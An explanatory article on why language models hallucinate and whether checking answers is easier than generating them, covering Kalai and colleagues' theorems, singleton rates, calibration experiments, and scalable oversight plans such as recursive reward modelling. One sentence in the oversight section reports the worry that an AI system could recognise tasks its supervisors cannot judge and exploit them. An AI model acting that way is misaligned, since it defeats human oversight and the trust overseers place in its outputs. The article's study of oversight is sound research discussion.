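# When a model's ability to judge validity limits the reliability of what it generates

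## Valid outputs, generators and judges

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict how text continues, and it answers a question by extending the text one small piece at a time. It can also be asked to judge whether a finished answer, its own or someone else's, is right. Researchers call the first task generation and the second verification or judging. The relation between them matters because language models still produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination, and a model that can detect a falsehood might be able to withhold it. It also matters for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided, because many oversight methods use one model to check another.

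### One question, two tasks

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI who is well known in his field but little known outside it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

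The generation task is to produce the date of Kalai's birthday, and the judging task is to say whether a proposed date, such as 15 June, is correct. A model that never saw the date in training has no information for either task. Its blind guess is right once in 365 tries (leaving out leap years) when generating and can be right half the time when judging, but this difference reflects only the number of options. Comparing the tasks is more informative for a model that saw the date once or twice in training. It may fail to produce the date and still recognise it, much as people who cannot recall a name can pick it from a list.

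The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, where a solution may be hard to find but quick to check, and from aesthetic ones, where a reader can recognise good prose without being able to write it. A birthday is purely factual and cannot be worked out by reasoning, so the birthday example suits questions about knowledge better than questions about proofs or programs.

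### The generator as a probability distribution

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a question $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For a fixed question, then, the model amounts to a very long list of possible answers, each with a probability. Asking the question draws one answer from the list, which is why DeepSeek-V3 could give three different dates in response to the same request.

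Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, exclude gibberish and divide the remaining, plausible outputs into valid outputs and errors. The generation error is the probability that an output drawn from the model is an error. In the birthday example, one date is correct and 364 are wrong, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over the calendar has a generation error of 364/365, or about 99.7 percent. A model that puts 60 percent on the correct date and the rest on wrong dates has a generation error of 40 percent.

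"I don't know" also counts as a valid output. Declining to answer in this or a similar way is called abstention, and a model can easily reach a generation error of zero by abstaining on every question. For this reason, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A model that recites random passages from an error-free training text also never errs. Neither model is much use, because both lack breadth, the share of all valid outputs that a generator covers. A low generation error is therefore impressive only if the model also answers a fair number of questions.

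What shapes a model's output probabilities depends on the stage of training. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes the usual order. Pre-training fits a next-word predictor to a large collection of text, and applying that predictor repeatedly gives the base model. Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour, partly to reduce hallucination. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly.

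Pre-training scores a model by the average of $-\log p$ over real text, which heavily penalizes assigning low probability to words that did occur. In ordinary prose, a date usually follows "was born on", so a base model that imitates such prose will tend to supply one there too, whether or not the correct date appeared in its training text.

### Calibration

A model's probabilities can be trustworthy even when its answers are not. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls a weather forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30 percent of the events the forecaster gives a 30 percent probability happen. A language model is likewise calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the things they describe occur.

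A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability for every person it has never heard of. It is perfectly calibrated, because one in 365 of its claims is true, as its probabilities imply, but it is wrong nearly every time it names a date. Calibration is useful when confidence varies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90 percent of the time. Users get a warning about errors from the model whose confidence tracks its correctness, while the other model's errors look just like its correct answers.

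Calibration can be more or less strict, which Kalai and colleagues illustrate with the same forecaster. One version requires only that his average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Another requires the same match on the days when his forecast exceeds a fixed level. Dawid's version is the strictest because it requires a match at each forecast level separately.

Base models do rather well on such tests. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question from a model, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked whether confidence matched accuracy, for example whether the largest group was correct on 70 percent of the questions where confidence was 70 percent. Across more than 650 such evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly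 all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident, though in one family of models, a version trained only to imitate example answers stayed better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between answers. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering.

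### The judge and its two kinds of mistake

One of two ways to get a verdict on validity from a language model is to use the probabilities it assigns as a generator. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on his work with Kalai, Vempala (2025) describes a probability-threshold classifier, which calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. For a birthday, the natural cut-off is 1/364, the probability each wrong date would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the wrong dates.

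The other way is to ask the model the question in words and use its answer. A model in this role is a judge, though many papers call it a "verifier". The two methods can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse.

A judge can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure combines these errors. It is better to report the true acceptance rate (the share of correct outputs the judge accepts) and the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs it accepts) separately. Davidson and colleagues measured both on statements about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4, then OpenAI's flagship, accepted 82 percent of the correct statements and 36 percent of the wrong ones.

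A model's accuracy on an equal mix of correct and wrong statements can rise even as it gets worse at catching errors. When the smaller GPT 5.4 mini spent more effort on reasoning, its accuracy rose from 63 to 67 percent. Its true acceptance rate rose from 71 to 91 percent, but its false acceptance rate also rose, from 46 to 57 percent. The model had mostly become more willing to accept statements, which left anyone relying on it to catch errors worse off. None of the models tested declined to give a verdict, although several declined to produce facts they were unlikely to get right.

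The reliability of accepted outputs also depends on how many of the candidates are correct. Suppose a judge with GPT 5.4's two rates looks at proposed birthdays. If half the proposals are correct, about 69 percent of those it accepts will be correct. If only one in ten is correct, the same judge's figure drops to about 20 percent. Its accuracy on that second mix is 66 percent, lower than the 90 percent that a useless judge would get by rejecting every proposal.

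### Which wrong answers?

Even when the mix of right and wrong answers is fixed, the wrong answers can vary in how hard they are to reject. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the capital of France, for which "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London". A judge can reject "Banana" with almost no knowledge of geography. If the question is someone's birthday, 30 February is similarly easy to reject, while a date from the life of another person with the same name would be harder.

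They tested the effect on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American chart of popular songs, by asking models whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. Some of the wrong songs were random picks from the top ten, and others had held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. The models rejected these near misses less often. In a regression that controlled for the year and the distance in weeks, near misses had roughly 40 percent lower odds of rejection for both GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Songs from the week just before or after were the hardest to reject.

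Kalai and colleagues define Is-It-Valid (IIV) classification, a test central to the debate, as sorting outputs into valid ones and errors. The test set is an equal mix of real valid examples and errors picked uniformly at random. For the birthday question, this means each of the 364 wrong dates is equally likely to be picked. The errors a model itself produces, by contrast, are mostly the ones to which it assigns the highest probability.

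An invented example shows how far apart the two error rates can be. Suppose a model gives 50 percent probability to the correct birthday, 50 percent to 15 June, and none to any other date. Its probability-threshold classifier accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. On the IIV test, it is wrong only when the random error is 15 June, about once in 728 cases. On the model's own answers, it accepts everything and is wrong half the time. Both rates correctly describe the same classifier, but they are hard to interpret without knowing where the wrong answers came from.

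### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A model that cannot tell Kalai's birthday from any other date will almost certainly give a wrong one if it has to name a date, but it can avoid the error if it is allowed to abstain. Vempala states the claim roughly as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate", but immediately adds that this cannot be true as it stands, because a model could always say "I don't know". The exact result is a lower bound on generation error, and it is meaningful only for models that are close to calibrated.

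Good judging does not guarantee good generation, at least for the kind of judging that the IIV test measures. The invented model is nearly perfect on that test, yet half of its answers are wrong. Poor calibration does not explain these errors, since the claims to which the model assigns a probability of 50 percent are true half the time. A lower bound on the generation error does not limit how high the error can be, so a good classifier is not necessarily a reliable generator.

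Another question is whether good judging can repair bad generation. Here the judge acts after the generator has finished, by picking among several proposed dates or blocking a bad one. Whether this helps depends on conditions that the other two questions leave out. The generator has to propose the correct date at least occasionally, and the judge has to tell it from the particular wrong dates proposed with it. If the generator never proposes the correct date, even a perfect judge can only replace wrong answers with no answer, which may be useful but does not provide Kalai's date of birth.

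Writers on this subject broadly hold one of three views. The first is that a model fitted to text will produce errors wherever it cannot tell valid outputs from invalid ones. The second is that checking is easier than producing, so a model can recognise good answers it could not reliably produce, and can use that ability to improve its output. The third is that checking is not easier in general, because for many tasks judging an answer correctly takes as much knowledge or work as producing a correct one.

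## The case that a generator inherits a classifier's errors

The view that models err wherever they cannot tell valid outputs from invalid ones rests on a theorem that Kalai and colleagues released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in revised form in *Nature* in May 2026. To produce only valid outputs, a model must put all its probability on valid candidates, so its probabilities implicitly classify each candidate as valid or invalid. If many of those classifications are wrong, some of the probability must be in the wrong place.

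Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. It turns any good calibrated generator into a good classifier, so generating well is at least as hard as classifying well. Whatever causes errors in classification should therefore cause errors in generation too. Kalai and colleagues' result applies to any probability distribution over outputs, whatever the model's architecture and whether or not it writes one word at a time. They assume the training text contains no falsehoods. Since real text contains many, they expect real error rates to be higher than their bound.

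### The theorem

Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs and $E$ the set of errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ for the number of outputs in each. Write $p$ for the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ for the model, and suppose for now that there is only one question. The IIV test then draws an output $x$ with probability

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/2 & \text{if } x \in V,\\ 1/(2|E|) & \text{if } x \in E. \end{cases}$$

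A valid output thus turns up in proportion to how common it is in real text. The probability-threshold classifier accepts $x$ when $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Call the set of outputs it accepts $T$, the share of the test it gets wrong $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$, and the generation error $\text{err}$. Theorem 1 of Kalai and colleagues is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|.$$

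A classifier that has learned nothing gets half the test wrong, and doubling that error rate gives a generation error close to 1. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the factor cannot be much larger than 2.

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when possible errors far outnumber valid outputs. For a question about someone's birthday, it is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" counts as a second valid output.

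The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at a single level of probability. It is the gap between the share of real text that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own outputs that it accepts. If the classifier accepts 70 percent of real statements and 90 percent of the statements the model generates, $\delta$ is 0.2. It can be estimated by counting the accepted statements in a sample of each.

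A good check on the formula is a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong about the correct date, which makes up half the test, and right about all the others, so its IIV error is 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, neither the model nor the training text has any probability on accepted outputs, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound on the generation error is therefore $1 - 1/364$, and the true error is 364/365, both about 99.7 percent.

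### The proof

The classifier can make a mistake by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid output. The proof matches each kind of mistake to errors that the model generates.

The easier half of the argument concerns errors that the classifier accepts. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so accepting one adds that much to the IIV error. The classifier accepts an output only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, so each accepted error adds more than twice as much to the generation error as to the IIV error.

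Rejected valid outputs are harder to account for, because a valid output is not a generation error. Suppose the classifier rejects 30 percent of real statements, which lowers its test score by 15 points. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also puts 30 percent of its own probability on rejected outputs. Very little of that probability can be on valid outputs, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, for a total of at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest, nearly 30 points, must be on errors.

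In symbols, let $B$ be the set of rejected outputs. Training text contains only valid outputs, so the rejected valid ones make up $p(B)/2$ of the test. The model's probability on rejected errors is then

$$\hat p(B \cap E) = \hat p(B) - \hat p(B \cap V) \;\ge\; p(B) - \delta - \frac{|V|}{|E|},$$

which is twice their contribution to the IIV error, less the two correction terms. Adding the accepted errors gives the theorem.

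This second half of the argument depends on calibration. A model that has not learned which rare statements are true could avoid errors by never making rare statements, but a calibrated model has to make them about as often as they appear in real text.

### Why pretraining tends to make δ small

To show that pretraining pushes $\delta$ down, Kalai and colleagues consider a small change to the model: multiply the probability of every accepted output by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is still 1. Apart from a constant, the training loss (the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over real text) becomes

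$$-\,p(T)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr).$$

At $s = 1$, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, and its size is $\delta$. In the example with 70 and 90 percent, the slope is positive, so the loss would fall if the model made all its accepted outputs slightly less likely. At a local minimum of the loss, no such improvement remains, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. A large network seems likely to meet this condition, since the adjustment varies only the single number $s$.

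The evidence from real models concerns related kinds of calibration, not $\delta$ itself. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models that answered directly were mostly well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which shows good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after.

Even the totally ignorant model has a $\delta$ of zero, so a small $\delta$ does not show that a model has learned anything. This helps the argument, because even a poor base model should come close to meeting such a weak condition.

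The theorem also holds for post-trained models, but $\delta$ may be large for them. Suppose the training text gives a person's birthday 80 percent of the time and otherwise declines to, and a model always declines. Its generation error is zero. Its classifier rejects the correct date, which makes up 40 percent of the test, so the doubled IIV error is 80 percent. $\delta$ is also 80 percent, so the two cancel. Kalai and colleagues accordingly describe hallucinations in the preprint as inevitable only for base models.

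### When the bound is empty

This lower bound is often zero or less, which makes it uninformative. However badly the classifier does, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \delta$ cannot exceed 1, so the bound cannot exceed $1 - |V|/|E|$. It is therefore uninformative whenever there are at least as many valid outputs as errors. This is always true of a yes-or-no question, which has one right answer and one wrong one, even if the model guesses at random. The ratio also counts every output equally, however rare. If there were 364 accepted ways to write "I don't know" and only one way to write each date, the birthday bound would be uninformative too.

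Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer many different questions, as real models do. It has the same form, but the cut-off becomes 1 divided by the smallest number of errors for any question, and the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers for any question divided by that smallest number of errors. A single yes-or-no question in a collection of a million birthday questions is therefore enough to make the bound for the whole collection uninformative. Since the theorem allows any distribution of questions, applying it to birthdays alone avoids this problem.

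The bound is also uninformative when the classifier is nearly perfect, as with the hypothetical model that splits its probability between the correct birthday and 15 June.

### Facts that appear only once

Making a prediction from the theorem requires knowing the size of the IIV error. For facts that follow no pattern, it can be estimated from the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024) found this link in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, before the general reduction existed. They distinguish arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model can work out systematic facts it has never seen by learning the rule, but no rule determines arbitrary facts, so it can know only those that appeared in training.

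The next step is to estimate how much of the real distribution of facts the training text missed. Alan Turing devised an estimator for this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It says that the chance that the next observation is something new is about equal to the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. This is because, if we pick one observation at random and treat it as the next to arrive, it is new to the rest of the sample exactly when it occurred once.

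Kalai and colleagues call the corresponding figure the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples $N$. If ten statements about birthdays include seven about Einstein and one each about three other people, the singleton rate is 3/10, not 3/4, because the denominator counts statements rather than people. The estimated chance that the next such statement is about someone new is therefore 30 percent.

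Theorem 3 of Kalai and colleagues applies when each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and the text either gives that answer or declines to. With a probability of at least 99 percent, any model trained on $N$ examples satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where sr is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. They also describe a calibrated model that does nearly this well. It memorizes every answer it has seen, and on unseen questions it declines as often as real text does and otherwise guesses uniformly. Its error is at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c|E_c|+1) + 13/\sqrt N$, again with a probability of at least 99 percent.

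For a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong answers per question and $\delta = 0$, the two formulas give the following figures.

| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10,000 | no bound | 32.9% |

Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. That summary is fair for very large collections, where the correction terms are close to zero. With 10,000 examples, the statistical correction is about 90 percentage points, so the lower bound vanishes. This does not mean that models trained on so little data would make fewer mistakes.

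Nothing in the training data depends on the answer to an unseen question, so the proof can treat that answer as picked at random after training, when the classifier's decisions are already fixed. Accepting a given date then adds exactly as much to the classifier's expected error on the question as rejecting it would. Accepting is very likely to be a mistake, but each wrong date is a tiny part of the test, while rejecting is rarely a mistake but misclassifies half the test when it is. The expected IIV error on unseen questions is therefore 1/2 for every possible classifier. Unseen questions thus add half their share of the distribution to the overall expected error, and doubling that contribution gives the share that training missed, which the singleton rate estimates.

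The 2024 version did not include prompts or abstentions, and its generality makes its lower bound weaker in other ways. At 99 percent confidence, the bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods from the singleton rate. For birthdays that term is about 82 percentage points, more than enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20 percent. The term for sample size is much smaller, at $7/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training documents. The bound therefore suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, like the lunches.

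Only measurement can show how common singletons are in real training text. Country capitals appear often, and models seldom get them wrong, while obituaries and town meeting minutes are full of details that appear nowhere else. Kalai and Vempala add that when frequencies follow a power law, as they often do in language, a constant fraction of items tends to appear only once even as the collection grows. More text would then add singletons as well as known facts.

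### A test with controlled training data

Nobody outside the laboratories can count the singletons in a commercial model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained their own models on data whose repetitions they controlled. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, all from the film database IMDb. Miao and Kearns repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. By adjusting the distribution's shape, they varied the singleton rate (which they call the "monofact rate") across its whole range. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it was not among the true facts.

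As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, hallucination rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theory predicts an increase, but with perfect calibration the bound would rise one for one with the singleton rate. A model at 100 percent singletons and 50 percent hallucination therefore satisfies the bound only if miscalibration and the smaller terms account for the other 50 points. Miscalibration did rise along with the singleton rate. But Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied with the model and the data, so they used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly.

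They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes such as birth date, home town and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. The models again hallucinated less, and also learned faster, when the singleton rate was lower.

Miao and Kearns also changed calibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. The bound allows a miscalibrated model to err less, so they deliberately made models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In the bigram models, extra weight on 312 of 5,000 statements halved hallucination in some cases. For the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28 percent, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40 percent. Its factual recall when prompted stayed about the same, though it would have kept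 improving without the intervention.

With GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10 percent. A lower bound is compatible with both results. Miscalibration allows a model to make fewer errors, but whether it does depends on which statements it becomes more confident about.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these experiments as showing that novelty in the training set drives hallucination, as the theory predicts. The experiments do support the predicted direction of the effect, but only in small models and on artificial data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

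Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, help to explain why some miscalibration reduces errors. They keep the main assumptions of the 2024 paper, that true statements are rare and that nothing distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood, but drop calibration. Under these assumptions, almost all the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data falls on errors. If there are at least a thousand unseen statements for every fact, then with 95 percent probability that share is at least 98 percent. Calibration matters in the original theorem because it forces the model to give probability to statements outside its training data. A miscalibrated model that does so anyway will also err, while one that concentrates on facts it has seen, as Miao and Kearns's repetition encourages, will err less.

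When Das and Srivastava repeated the bigram experiment, the share of new statements and the share of hallucinations matched exactly. They also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that the two rates stayed close, whether a person or one of four language models judged the output. In that experiment, however, an error was a text that did not pass for a review, so the result applies more to garbled writing than to false facts. None of this covers systematic facts, where a model that has learned the rule can generate a new statement that is true.

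### Errors that come from the model

Singletons cannot explain every hallucination. Academics advertise their work, so a typical article appears in many places, including its author's web page, publication indexes and other articles' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there was no statistical reason for models to invent references, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. These errors are consistent with the theorem, because a lower bound near zero still allows them, but they must have another cause.

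*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that models asked who wrote a paper hallucinated less often the more citations the paper had, across models and disciplines. Citation counts also correlated with how often a paper's title appeared on the web and in a large text collection. This hints that repetition may continue to help well after a fact's second appearance. If so, a statistic that separates only facts seen once from facts seen more often will miss part of the effect.

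Limited memory is one possible cause. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has seen every fact and only has to classify statements as facts or non-facts. They prove how much memory this takes when facts are rare among plausible statements. A model that must accept every fact needs $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of non-facts it wrongly accepts. Accepting one non-fact in a thousand requires about 10 bits per fact, and each further halving of $\varepsilon$ requires one more bit. If training scores the model's confidence with the usual logarithmic loss, a model with too little memory does best by assigning the same high confidence to all the facts and some non-facts. Small transformers trained on random strings behaved this way, as did larger models fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

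Guo and Li stress that, unlike in Kalai and colleagues' setting, nothing forces their model to assign probability to facts it has not seen. Their result still matters for the reduction because it shows that a classifier can make errors even when the data are complete.

A model can also be of the wrong kind for the task. Let $G$ be the family of all classifiers that one can make from a given type of model by choosing its parameters and a cut-off, and let $\text{opt}(G)$ be the lowest IIV error that any of them achieves. If even the best classifier in the family does badly, every generator of that type must err. For questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove this without assuming any calibration. With $C$ as the smallest number of choices for any question, their Theorem 4 is

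$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(G).$$

Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem in the supplement by picking the cut-off at random between 0 and 1. The classifier then accepts an answer with the same probability that the model gives it. It therefore rejects the correct answer as often as the model fails to generate it, which contributes $\text{err}/2$ to the IIV error. Wrong answers contribute at most $\text{err}/(2(C-1))$, because the test spreads its invalid examples over at least $C-1$ of them. The average IIV error over all cut-offs is at most the sum of the two, and the best cut-off does at least as well as the average. Rearranging gives the theorem. It has no calibration term because a model that has to answer must put any probability it doesn't give to the correct answer on wrong ones.

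Theorem 4 gives a useful bound for yes-or-no questions, where Theorem 1 never does. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. In their example, one sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of", the other begins "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The last two words before the ending are "out of" in both sentences, so a trigram model must give each ending the same probability in both. The IIV error is therefore at least 1/2 at any cut-off. With two choices, the theorem gives a generation error of at least 1/2, which more training text cannot lower.

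Modern models can use much more context, but they can still fail in other ways. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, so they attribute the difference to the models themselves.

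## The case that checking is easier than producing

Kalai and colleagues' reduction turns a good generator into a good classifier, but not the reverse. The second view holds that this difference is useful because, if checking is easier than producing, people and models can use checking to obtain answers they could not reliably produce.

### The everyday argument

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the fullest case for this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Spectators who could not play professional football can see who is winning, and shoppers who could not build a smartphone can choose between two. Managers have to judge an employee's work in far less time than the employee spends on it. Leike infers that these judgments must work to some extent, because otherwise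 companies that put little time into performance reviews would outcompete the rest.

Leike's figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. The committees still agreed on 77 percent of their decisions to accept or reject. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, and Leike claims only that checking is easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

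He names exceptions too. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some encrypted data contains one. He also warns that deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find than ordinary ones.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made an even stronger claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had argued that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied that this was probably wrong because in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". This is a claim about relative difficulty, so judging research could still be hard even if it is easier than doing it.

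### Why oversight plans rely on it

Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating the results. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would also be in trouble, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again.

People will not be able to evaluate everything unaided, so the plan also uses AI to help them. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a model that writes a large program. A person is unlikely to find every bug in it. But if a second model points to a line and supplies an input that makes the program fail, the person can confirm the bug fairly easily.

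Leike imagines repeating this step in a process called recursive reward modelling. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to help judge harder tasks, and train a better assistant on those. He sees a difficulty in knowing when to trust the assistant, since a system might recognise that a task is too hard for its supervisors to judge and exploit that.

The early evidence was mixed. Leike reported in 2022 that people found 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they read a model's critiques. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a harder test with computer code, in which a model trained to point out bugs missed fewer of them than ChatGPT did. People judged programs slightly better on average with the model's help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

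Christiano says that the principle is not part of his central hopes for alignment, and that his research focuses on cases where almost every factor turns out badly. If checking proved no easier than producing, Leike's plan would suffer much more than Christiano's.

### Finding a route and checking one

Computer science offers a more exact version of the claim. In one example, six towns, A to F, are joined by eight roads (AB, AD, AE, BD, BF, CD, CE and CF), and the task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking the proposal A–D–B–F–C–E–A takes six lookups, and all six roads exist. The proposal A–B–D–C–F–E–A fails at the fifth step because no road joins F and E.

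Finding the trip takes more work. There are 60 possible round trips, ignoring the starting point and direction, and only one is correct. A solver can avoid trying them all by noticing that E and F have only two roads each, so the trip must use all four of those roads. With 20 towns, there are about 60 quadrillion possible trips, but checking a proposed trip still takes only 20 lookups.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Deciding whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every city exactly once, is in NP because the trip itself is the proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P. If they are right, no program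 can find a Hamiltonian cycle in polynomial time on every map that has one.

This concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, and many individual cases are easy, including the six towns. It also concerns the best possible programs, and a model trained on text may not have learned to do what the best checking program does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, add that a simpler task does not necessarily take fewer examples to learn. If the judge and the generator are networks of the same design, training must select from as many possible judges as possible generators.

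Nor does the argument cover facts like birthdays, because the question contains nothing against which to check a proposed date.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, an AI model produced an answer that was hard to find but easy to check. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra about maps that take several complex numbers and use polynomials to compute the same number of new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture held that such a polynomial map must also send distant points to different places.

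The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables on 20 July. He had found it with Claude Fable, a model made by his employer, Anthropic, according to Monash Lens, in *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*. With $u = 1 + z_1z_2$ and $v = 4 + 3z_1z_2$, the map is

$$F = \bigl(u^3z_3 + z_2^2uv,\;\; z_2 + 3z_1u^2z_3 + 3z_1z_2^2v,\;\; 2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3\bigr).$$

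Its Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, which takes some routine algebra to confirm. What remains is to find two points that the map sends to the same place. The point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ goes to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $u$ and $v$ are $-\tfrac12$, and the three outputs are

$$-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0.$$

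The map sends the two points to the same value, so the conjecture is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called verifying the counterexample extremely quick and thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have terms of degree up to 18, and every term except the constant has to cancel. By Tao's formula, that makes 1,329 conditions (his post misprints the total as 1,299), while each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

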